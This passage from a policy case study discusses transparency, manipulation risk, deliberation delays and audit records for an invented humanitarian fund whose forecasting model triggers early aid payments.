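Thompson and Gibbins want models to be permanently open, so that outsiders can check and improve them. But if the fund publishes exactly how reported attacks affect the score, a governor can calculate how many attacks to invent to trigger a $1 million payment, and every false payment leaves less money for people who are really in danger. A government that wants to hide a war could instead report no attacks.

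Thompson and Gibbins describe how a payment can depend on very little data. Insurance-like bonds failed to pay Mexico after a hurricane in 2014 and paid a reduced amount after another in 2015. In both cases, an unofficial storm chaser's air-pressure readings strongly influenced the official estimate. Thompson and Gibbins do not accuse him of manipulation, but note that an insurer or a client could send someone to take readings and report only the ones that suited them.

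Publishing a forecast can also endanger people directly. Kjærum and Madsen warn that one side in a conflict might see the forecast and attack the other first. Sharing it only with the authorities does not solve this problem if the authorities are fighting in the war.

The exception in clause 5.5 for dangerous algorithms probably covers a current map of where people will flee. It less clearly covers the risk of false reporting, which mainly threatens the fund's budget, though losing that money could lead to deaths. Under clause 5.3, one of the authorities with a right of access may be the government that falsifies the data.

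A sensible compromise would be to show the full model and the current map only to an independent reviewer, and to use some data that governments do not control, such as satellite images. But the fund still has to explain its refusals, and someone who collected the main reasons from 174 letters could work out roughly how the model weighs them. Vaguer letters would protect the model better but make it harder for districts to dispute a refusal.

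### When deliberation takes time that early aid lacks

The UN can release relief money within minutes of a trigger, but reviews take much longer. The Centre for Humanitarian Data expected each review to take one or two months, but the one for Burkina Faso lasted from May to December.

The fund can usually hold its public discussion before a season begins, but the conflict remains when a useful forecast arrives just before a dangerous season. If the fund relies on its analysts for one more season while people deliberate, it will miss two crises that the forecast would have caught but avoid 11 false alarms.

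Whether this delay does harm depends on the ratio. If a missed crisis is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, waiting does as much net harm as nine false alarms (2 × 10 − 11). If it is only four times as bad, waiting prevents as much net harm as three false alarms would cause (11 − 2 × 4). The fund therefore needs at least a provisional ratio to decide whether to wait for the discussion that should set the ratio.

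The fund could adopt the two-stage version for one season, with a provisional ratio that expires automatically so that it does not become permanent just because no meeting was held. It could also record what aid the forecast alone would have triggered and give the residents those results.

### Where the reading rules stop helping

Under the Declaration's rules for interpreting its principles, no principle ranks above another, so the fund cannot justify explaining nothing by citing the lives it saves. The principles also limit one another, so the fund should withhold a map that would be dangerous to publish, but not the payment threshold. Coherence requires the fund to weigh missed crises against false alarms in the same ratio for similar districts. If it treats a missed crisis as four times as bad as a false alarm in one country and 12 times as bad in another, it must give a reason.

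The rules do not determine whether to use four or 12, because a fund could apply either consistently. They also do not determine how vague a refusal letter may be, or how many weeks of discussion are worth the risk of missing a crisis. Someone with recognised authority has to decide, so the fund should settle the roles of its residents, donors and governing body before the season begins.

### Records for an outside reviewer

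An outside reviewer can test those decisions only with good records. OCHA's review process asks for a description of the model, an implementation plan and several assessments. In Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023), a study of that process, one worry was that organisations might leave out information that made them look bad. The reviewers were volunteers, and the organisation under review did not have to make the changes they suggested. A reviewer of the invented fund should therefore have a contractual right to inspect the original records:

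- every forecast as the fund received it, including those for refused districts, with the date and version of the model
- the analysts' own choices, written down before they saw the forecast
- what later happened in all 200 districts, and who counted the displaced people
- the data behind each forecast, with gaps, corrections and changes of source marked
- the ratio and threshold, who chose them, their reasons and any objections
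- warnings from local people, and what staff did with them
- refusal letters, requests for review and the answers
- payments, including what the money achieved where no crisis followed
- contracts with suppliers, and their notices of faults and model changes
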